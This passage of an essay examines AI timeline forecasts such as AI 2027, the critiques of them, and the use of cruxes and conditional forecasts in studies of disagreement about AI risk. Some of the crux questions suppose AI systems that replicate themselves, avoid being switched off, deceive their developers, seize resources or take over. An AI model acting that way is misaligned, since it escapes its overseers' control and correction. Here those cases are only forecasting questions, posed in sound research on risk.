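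An early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and projected when that much would be available, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson kept the comparison with the brain in a later model, added the effect of AI on AI research, and got 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. Putting the new figures into his model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s without changing the rest of the argument. But updating the figures doesn't show whether the comparison with the brain is sound, and the AI Futures Project has replaced that comparison with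 measurements of what AI systems can do.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. (A later section covers how accurate its predictions have been.) A supplement to the story, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system must also need so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of what it has.

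Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by timing skilled people on it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, such as 80%.

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
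| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | Judgment, from measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) | A few recent measurements and an argument about long tasks |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgment |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | Past price falls, adjusted by judgment |
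| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | Judgment |

The argument about long tasks is that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. Lifland and Jurkovic say it's unclear whether this is also true for AI.

Most of the inputs are ranges. The program draws a value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. Both forecasters' median dates were in 2027, with 80% intervals from 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and from 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

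### Ten doublings in numbers

The main calculation is short enough to do by hand. The authors count working time, so 1.5 months is about 250 hours. Doubling 15 minutes ten times gives 256 hours, which meets Jurkovic's requirement. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction a less time than the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

months. With T = 4.5, a = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 45 × (1 − 0.349), or about 29 months. Lifland's requirement of 10 years, or 20,000 working hours, takes about 16.3 doublings.

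| How doubling times change | Months to Jurkovic's requirement | Months to Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% longer | 72 | 168 |
| No change (exponential growth) | 45 | 73 |
| Each takes 10% less time | 29 | 37 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months if growth is exponential, but only eight if doublings keep getting faster. How much their disagreement about the requirement matters therefore depends largely on the choice of curve.

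These figures are based on AI research continuing at its 2024 pace, but AI that codes well should speed up research. The model therefore multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning progress from better methods, by a factor that starts at about 1.1. Jurkovic thinks this factor will reach 5.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. In the model, algorithms account for half of AI progress, and AI does not speed up the other half, which comes from computing power. At that point, overall progress therefore runs at (5.5 + 1) / 2 = 3.25 times the 2024 pace. Jurkovic's 29 months, plus four for cost and speed, make 33 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the original program converts to about 20 calendar months.

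Lifland puts more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to cross each gap between those tasks and real work. Lifland's median with this method was 2028, while forecasters from FutureSearch got 2032. The FutureSearch forecasters allowed more time than Lifland for handling work without ready-made tests (18.3 months, compared with his 6) and large codebases (11 months, compared with 3), but less for handling longer tasks (12.7 months, compared with 18).

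### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) went through the equations and the code. Much of the critique concerns the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings can't exceed T / a, where T is the time the first doubling takes and a is the fractional reduction per doubling. With the central values, this limit is 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever time horizon it starts from.

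Suppose the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Reaching Jurkovic's requirement would then take about 46 doublings. Those doublings would take 17 years with exponential growth but just under 45 months on the accelerating curve, only 15 months longer than starting from 15 minutes. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

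titotal accepts that a curve can be useful over a short period even if it breaks down later. But that requires good evidence for this particular curve, and the authors had chosen the 10% without giving a reason for that number or any range around it. METR's data consisted of 11 points, and titotal drew six curves that one could defend as fitting them, sometimes by finding a reason to ignore the early points.

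| Curve | Jurkovic's requirement met | Lifland's requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential, at the fast pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, never infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential, at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
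| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these. The last was already hard to defend by 2026, because METR's measured horizons have lengthened a great deal since, but in mid-2025 the data could not rule it out.

The critique also found mismatches between the write-up and the program. The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best experts, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fitted curve's 80% interval. A graph that the authors had shared widely as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. When titotal ran the formula for AI's research speedup backwards to 2022, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had slowed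 researchers down.

### The reply and the corrections

Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the mistakes titotal had found, and agreed that the graph did not represent the model well. He still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that the forecast was the best available.

The authors defend the curve mainly by arguing that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible, the trend must eventually become steeper than exponential. They also argue that changing only the starting point misuses the model, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. A much shorter starting horizon should therefore come with slower initial doublings. On their curve, an AI system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling.

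This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but it also makes two of the inputs depend on each other, which the original write-up omitted. The argument from infinite horizons is weaker support for the forecast, because a trend that must bend upward eventually could stay exponential for the next ten doublings. Lifland had partly allowed for this in May 2025, a month before the critique appeared. In his revised model, acceleration begins immediately in 25% of runs and becomes more likely as the horizon grows.

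The May revision moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because of suggestions by another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change. Allowing for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more research, had the largest effect and added 13 months. Making acceleration more likely at longer horizons added five months.

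The odd result for 2022 came from a bug. Only the extra speed, the multiplier minus 1, was supposed to grow by a constant percentage as AI progressed. With Lifland's final multiplier of 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87, but the program applied the growth to the whole multiplier and got √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. According to a note added in December 2025, the effect on the median was about nine months. Together, the corrections, which required no new measurements of AI, moved the simpler method's median to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

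### The successor and a simpler rival

AI Futures Project published a replacement model at the end of 2025. With every input at its central value and an accelerating trend, the old model gave January 2027 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder, and the new one gives December 2031. The group breaks down the five-year difference.

| Change | Delay | Argument or new data? |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years | Argument, including diminishing returns and the bug |
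| Computing power for experiments becomes a separate input | 1 year | Argument |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Revised projections |
| Other inputs change, mostly those for the time horizon | 1 year | Partly data: 0.6 years came from slower growth in 80% horizons than predicted |

So about an eighth of the delay clearly came from new measurements, and the group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. But news did change some forecasts. The blogger Zvi reports in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication.

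The new model still depends heavily on the shape of the trend. With purely exponential growth, Kokotajlo's date for full automation of coding, a somewhat easier milestone, moves five years later, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the input for how fast doublings speed up can move this milestone from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that nobody can estimate that input well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined, and favors directly measuring how much AI speeds up people's work.

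The simpler model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. It doesn't separate coding from the skill of choosing good experiments, so it can't forecast how fast AI would improve after automating research. Its date of about 2032 for almost complete automation is close to the larger model's date for a superhuman coder, but the milestones differ, so the agreement is mild support at best. Lifland was still discussing when time horizons might become infinite in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026).

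### What models can hide

Critics of AI forecasts often object more to the equations than to the inputs, because the equations can determine the result whatever inputs are chosen. Someone who doubts that time horizons will ever be infinite can't express that doubt by adjusting the accelerating curve, because every positive value of the parameter a leads to an infinite time horizon. The AI 2027 model let that person choose an exponential curve instead, but growth on that curve also accelerated once the program added the effect of faster research. Lifland replies that his group's models don't assume an explosive speed-up. AI Futures Project reports that in the new model, improvements in AI's research judgment alone are enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of runs. That answers the objection that the equations guarantee an explosion, but a critic who rejects the equations altogether still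 needs a different model, such as METR's.

A median can also be more precise than the reasons for it justify. Forecasters can use ranges for a model's inputs as well as for probabilities. If a forecaster can't say why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, rather than 5% or 15%, she can calculate the result for all three. Lifland's 37 months then becomes a range of 28 to 51. Lifland thinks people still need probabilities because they can't avoid decisions that depend on the date, such as whether to start law school. But the range would be enough for many decisions. For example, someone who would start law school whether superhuman coders were 28 or 51 months away doesn't need the median.

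titotal worries most about readers who mistake the work for something more solid. Nearly a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and titotal has seen people base life decisions on the forecast. Few of them could have known that the program ignored the RE-Bench curve. titotal doesn't mind rough models as an exercise, but objects to people "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research", and recommends plans that would work out acceptably across very different AI futures. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer saying that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It would have been more useful in April, when most of those readers arrived.

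The modellers' best reply is that everyone who forecasts AI relies on judgment, and a model lets others see and correct that judgment. Zvi makes the same point when he says that the way to get a critique this thoughtful is to post the wrong answer at length and listen to the feedback. The nine-month error is good evidence for this, because nobody could have found it if Lifland had only written that AI would speed up AI research a lot. But finding it took a physicist's spare time and an article almost as long as the original, so publishing a model doesn't mean that anyone has checked it. A bad model can also be worse than none. For example, Paul Samuelson's economics textbook repeatedly projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

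Hickman thinks building models trains a forecaster's judgment without replacing it, which fits how Lifland and Kokotajlo used theirs. In April 2025 Lifland's preferred method gave December 2028, but he put his overall median at 2030 because he expected the model to have unknown flaws. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. He made a similar adjustment to the new model's date for the automation of coding, moving it from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo intuitively expected an earlier date than the new model gave, but he mostly went with the model. It is too early to tell which of them adjusted well, but both published the model's forecast and their own, so readers can see how each of them adjusted.

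### The minimum to publish

A reader needs five things to check a model. The table gives them for the ten-doubling calculation with Jurkovic's requirement, before any speed-up of research.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Start: 15 minutes, measured by METR. First doubling: 4.5 months, judged from measured trends. Each doubling 10% faster: judgment. Requirement: 250 working hours, judgment |
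| Structure | 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months for n doublings. The formula has no meaning beyond 45 months, and anyone who changes the starting horizon must also change the first doubling time |
| Alternative structures | Exponential growth: 45 months instead of 29. Doublings that slow by 10% each: 72 months. Growth that levels off below 250 hours: never |
| Sensitivity | First doubling of 2.5 or 9 months: 16 or 59 months. Each doubling 5% or 15% faster: 36 or 24 months. Lifland's requirement: 37 months |
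| Adjustments by judgment | None here. A forecaster who expects regulation to cause delays might report 40 months, and should then publish both 29 and 40, with the reason for the difference |

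## Naming what would change the forecast

Some of the inputs that matter most to a forecast will become known within a few years. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast on the main question, and a forecaster can name her cruxes without a model. If she puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, she can say which events before 2030 would raise or lower that figure, and by how much. Other people can then check whether she changes her mind as she said she would.

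### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, a forecaster needs a probability for C, a probability for U if C happens, and a probability for U if it doesn't. These have to average back to her present forecast:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Ana, an invented forecaster, gives catastrophe a 10% chance. Her crux is the claim, also invented, that a developer's newest model will misreport its own actions more often at the end of 2028 than at the end of 2026. She gives the claim a 40% chance, and she would put catastrophe at 16% if it is true and 6% if it is false. Her numbers are coherent, because 0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 6% = 10%. If she had said 16% and 10%, the weighted average would be 12.4%, and that should already be her forecast. So if one answer to a crux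 would raise her forecast, the other must lower it.

The rule also limits how likely a low forecast is to rise. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% contradicts herself if she gives more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. In Hickman's power-grid example, the person whose forecast was one in a million broke this limit.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected conditional forecasts during the joint project between sceptics and people worried about AI. They asked for the first two probabilities and calculated the third, but still had to drop 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total. The group medians they report need not satisfy the rule, because each median can come from a different person.

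Ana may give 16% because she sees misreporting as a sign of how AI development is going, not because she thinks it would itself cause six extra points of risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a new AI regulation, which might reduce risk even though its passing suggests that AI has become alarming. They think most participants took such signs into account, so readers can't tell from the answers whether participants considered a policy good or bad. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a related study raised the same problem about "warning shots", meaning early harms from AI. A warning shot suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting, and the commenter saw no obvious reason why the first effect should be larger.

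### A gap that can widen or narrow

Ben, also invented, is less worried than Ana.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true | 40% | 20% | |
| Catastrophe, present forecast | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| Catastrophe if the claim is true | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| Catastrophe if the claim is false | 6% | 0.75% | 5.25 points |

If the claim comes true, both become more worried but end up further apart. Ana gives the claim a 40% chance, so she expects a gap of 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 5.25 = 8.75 points. Ben gives it a 20% chance, so he expects a gap of 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 5.25 = 7 points.

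If Ben adopted Ana's 40% for the claim and changed nothing else, his forecast would rise to 1.25%, and the gap would be 8.75 points. If Ana adopted Ben's 20%, hers would fall to 8%, and the gap would be 7 points. These are the same gaps they expect once they learn whether the claim came true, so the narrowing they expect comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the claim is. If they agreed on that, neither would expect the answer to change the gap on average. Most of their disagreement is about something else, since Ben's forecast would still be far below Ana's if he shared her view of the claim.

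Measured as a ratio, the gap shrinks whether the claim turns out to be true or false. Ana's forecast is now ten times Ben's, and it will be eight times his in either case.

### Measuring a crux

The institute uses two measures. Value of information is how far one person expects the answer to a crux to move her forecast. It depends on the size of the change and how likely the change is, so a shocking event that she considers almost impossible has little value. The institute uses logarithms because it considers a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The distance between a new probability p and an old one q is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

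D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Value of information is the average of this distance over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

With base-10 logarithms, this reproduces the worked example in Rosenberg and colleagues. For Ana, the distance is 0.00749 if the claim is true and 0.00444 if it is false, so the value of information is 0.4 × 0.00749 + 0.6 × 0.00444 = 0.0057. That number is hard to interpret alone, so the institute divides it by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone with a 10% forecast, that value is 0.141, so Ana's crux has 4.0% of the maximum value. Ben's has a value of 0.00046, or 1.9% of his maximum.

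Value of discrimination is how much closer two people can expect to be once they know the answer. To measure the disagreement between probabilities a and b, the institute adds the distances in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a). For Ana and Ben this comes to 0.094 now, 0.136 if the claim is true and 0.049 if it is false. They disagree about how likely each case is, so the institute takes the geometric mean of their odds. Ana's odds on the claim are 2/3 and Ben's are 1/4, which gives combined odds of about 0.41, or a probability of 29%. Then

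VOD = disagreement now − (0.29 × disagreement if true + 0.71 × disagreement if false)

which is about 0.020, or 21% of the present disagreement. A negative result means that the two people should expect to end up further apart.

The answer depends heavily on whose probabilities are used and on how the gap is measured.

| Measure | Expected reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| Points, by Ana's probability for the claim | 3% |
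| Points, by Ben's | 22% |
| Points, by their combined probability | 13% |
| The institute's measure | 21% |

Someone who reports that a crux will close a fifth of a disagreement should therefore say which measure they used.

### What the joint project found

Participants and researchers in the joint project came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. The table shows five of the questions that were most valuable to one group or the other. Each group's value is the median share of the maximum, and the last column shows the result for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant. Alignment research is about getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

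| Question, with a deadline in 2030 | Value to the worried group | Value to the sceptics | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | 0% | Widens by 10.33% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia declare war on each other, and it lasts at least a year | 2.04% | 0% | Narrows by 2.11% |
| METR or a similar group concludes that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 1.35% | 0.90% | Narrows by 5.35% |
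| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | Narrows by 0.57% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | None |

Ana and Ben's 21% is therefore far higher than any of these. The question about METR was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most. Its median pair were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a worried participant at 22.9% (both pseudonyms). Yael would move to 30.5% if the answer were yes and to 19.4% if it were no, while Blake would stay close to 0.2% either way. Rosenberg and colleagues translate the 5.35% into an expected fall in the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, although averaging the two possible gaps with their own weights gives about 21.7. By either figure, the question would remove only about one point of the gap.

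Even that small convergence would come mostly from the worried group lowering its forecasts if METR finds nothing. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought such a finding only 1% likely.

For each group, the most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This probably reflects trust in those people's judgement rather than a willingness to follow the crowd. Only someone who trusts alignment researchers will assume that the researchers changed their minds for a good reason. The question about alignment researchers would therefore increase the disagreement between the groups, since the worried participants would change their forecasts and most sceptics wouldn't.

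Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. Sometimes the wording was the problem. Both groups cared about whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, but one question on this required only four published demonstrations, which some participants thought would be easy to produce.

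### Asking experts for better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, a separate study by the institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews could produce better cruxes. They held hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would considerably change that person's forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. They arranged the events in a tree, with later events depending on earlier ones, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

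The researchers turned the results into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the joint project spent about a minute judging each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Finally, the researchers compared 13 of the 75 questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

On average, the interview questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The most informative interview question was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. It had 6.34% of the maximum value, while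 the best popular question had 0.28%.

With only eight judges, one person can have a large effect on the average. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, among other things. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of that person's total risk therefore came from cases where this happened, and the question scored 25% of the maximum value for them. The group's average score was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%. If the question had scored 0.5% overall, with nothing else changed, the interview questions for 2030 would have been about six times as informative as the popular ones, instead of nine times.

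The comparison also favours the interview questions in two other ways. The researchers chose most of the 13 because they did well in the first round, which included some of the same superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. People who write questions for a platform usually aren't trying to find good cruxes for extinction. The study is decent evidence that asking people what would change their minds works better than picking popular questions, but the ratio of nine is very uncertain. The interview questions for 2030 averaged only about 1.2% of the maximum value.

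Eleven experts worried about AI also judged some of the questions, with four to six experts per question. They tended to favour questions about AI capabilities and alignment, while the superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harm. McCaslin and colleagues regard this difference as only weak evidence because the groups were small.

### Why good cruxes are rare

Events before 2030 can provide only limited information about a risk that extends to 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, people would already disagree less. But that doesn't follow if they disagree about the answer, as another example in the paper shows. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. Alice thinks such growth is 1% likely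 and Bob thinks it is 44% likely, so learning the answer would remove more than 99% of their disagreement. The real participants had no crux like this because they disagreed about what the events would imply for the risk as well as about whether they would happen.

Participants sometimes disagreed about whether an event would be good or bad news. Ten said that world economic growth of more than 15% in any year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said it would make it less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming.

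People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If the crux is whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that only technically counts. They might then give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same incident.

Judging cruxes one at a time ignores the correlations between them. A world where AI systems seize resources is probably also one where they deceive their developers, so discovering the second after the first would change the forecast less than discovering it alone. McCaslin and colleagues tested this by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. When the superforecasters had judged the four events separately, their answers implied that the events would multiply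 the risk by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 on average. Together these factors would multiply the risk by more than 1,400, raising the group's average forecast of 0.25% to far above 100%. When seven of the superforecasters considered the four events together, the factor was 10.7. Some extreme answers in the separate averages exaggerate the contrast, but combining the effects of cruxes that were judged separately is clearly a mistake.

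Finally, people may not change their forecasts as they said they would. Many of the worried participants in the joint project expected new AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public had started paying more attention to the risk, and one of the three went from 60% to 30%.

Conditional forecasts can also change when people think for longer. The worried group spent ten minutes forecasting the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and their median was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, their median was 17%, lower than their forecast without the event. Individual answers to the second question ranged from 6% to 90%. Little is known about how accurate or well calibrated such forecasts are, so a value of information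 calculated from them to two decimal places is much less certain than it looks.

### Answers by late 2026

Most of the joint project's questions have deadlines in 2030. They can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the deadline. A list of the questions resolved by 2026 would therefore contain only events that happened, and readers could learn little from it about which group forecast better.

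Two of the five questions in the table above depend on what superforecasters think in 2030, so they can't resolve early. The question about war is still open in October 2026, because a yes would require two of the four powers to have declared war by October 2025, and none had. The question about alignment researchers could resolve as yes early if three of the five researchers say what it specifies, and the question about METR could do so if an evaluator reaches the conclusion it specifies.

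The METR question may be hard to judge. A commenter on another post by the Forecasting Research Institute asked what avoiding deactivation meant. It might mean that copies of the system restart each other automatically, or that the system can break into secure private computing clusters, which the commenter thought would take a team of human engineers. A question about whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system for seeking power is also open to argument. A single instance of hacking by a system that cost at least $10 million would count as seeking power, but it isn't obvious whether stopping a training run would count as disabling the system.

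Forecasters can update before 2030, because each month without a yes is some evidence that the answer will be no. In spring 2023, Yael thought a yes on the METR question was 31.5% likely. If she considered a yes equally likely to come in any month and had seen none by October 2026, she should now give it about 19%. Her conditional forecasts would then imply about a 21.5% chance of catastrophe (0.19 × 30.5% + 0.81 × 19.4%), down from 22.9%.

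Ana can make her crux more useful by writing down the 16% and the 6% now, along with the resolution criteria and her reasons for both numbers. If the claim turns out to be false and in 2029 she still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, she should be able to point to other evidence that raised her forecast again.

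## Exchanging reasons with people who disagree

Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters in the previous section, could each write down everything that would change their mind without ever meeting. The next step is for them to read and answer each other's reasons. In the two most ambitious attempts at this on AI risk, people exchanged reasons for months and disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. A group of newcomers changed their views much more after a single hour, but nobody knows whether their new views were closer to the truth.

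### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 169 people took part, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's written reasons. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

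Rewards for accuracy don't work on questions about 2100, so for those the institute used reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The organisers randomly divide proven forecasters into teams and reward each team for predicting the median of another team's forecasts.

Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. If her penalty is the squared distance from that median, she expects a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 for reporting her own view and none for reporting 1%. So the method seems to reward her for guessing what others believe. Karger and colleagues reply that under the right rules, which must discourage collusion and lazy guessing, her best strategy is still to look for the true answer, because the other team is looking for it too and will probably find any good argument she finds. Even then, the method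 penalises Ana if her 10% depends on something the other team doesn't know or doesn't believe.

The proposal therefore treats reciprocal scores as a "silver standard" and recommends asking forecasters for both their own forecast and their prediction of the other team's. On short-range questions, reciprocal scores have been highly correlated with scores based on actual outcomes, but no one can check whether this also holds for questions about 2100.

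The experts' final median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' forecasts for the near future were often much closer. For example, the experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues say that the lack of persuasion makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were methodically weighing clues about the distant future. On this account, participants looked for such evidence more freely when no outcome was likely to embarrass them. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's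 long-range forecasts would be.

One would expect these overestimates from people who mostly talk to others who share their worry. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias. Someone who believes AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to make extreme forecasts about the next two years.

Some readers blamed the tournament's format. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Scott Alexander, who suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a few months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI. Damien Laird wrote that team members posted fewer comments as the tournament went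 on.

### Eight weeks with chosen opponents

The institute tried to meet these criticisms in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. In this kind of project, opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence together, and publish the result whichever side it supports. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the approach because he was frustrated with scholars who talked past each other, according to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*. Evidence from 2100 is not yet available, so the institute asked its participants to look for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030.

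In the tournament, the 11 sceptics had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and written good rationales. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world. Most of them also attended sessions where they could question experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British research agency ARIA. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with an opponent, usually joined by a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. Participants also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times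 when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The forecasts were about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

| | Start | End |
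|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics' mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics' range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group's mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Worried group's range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The worried group accounted for almost all the movement in the medians when measured in percentage points, but both groups moved by similar small amounts in odds. The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2 and the worried group's fell by a factor of 1.33. The sceptics' mean fell while their median rose, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

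The arguments account for little of this. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had come to think that an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. GPT-4 had just come out, and the project had no comparison group, so its results don't show how much two months of news alone would have changed the same people's forecasts.

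### Why they stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The simplest is that the two sides hadn't understood each other, but when participants listed the three best arguments on each side at the end of the project, the lists mostly matched. Both the sceptics and the worried participants summarising them listed the arguments that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The sceptics in turn knew that their opponents considered alignment hard, progress fast and developers under pressure to be careless.

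Each side left out an argument the other had made. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' list omitted one worried participant's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The omission could matter a lot because, as the section on premises showed, whether forecasters count steps to catastrophe or steps to survival can determine their answer. But only one person made the argument, and the sceptics may have known it without ranking it among the best three. The worried group's summary omitted the sceptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction.

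People can also summarise an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the worried group. Six of the 11 worried participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them.

A second explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen before 2030. But as the previous section described, resolving the best crux for bringing them together was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

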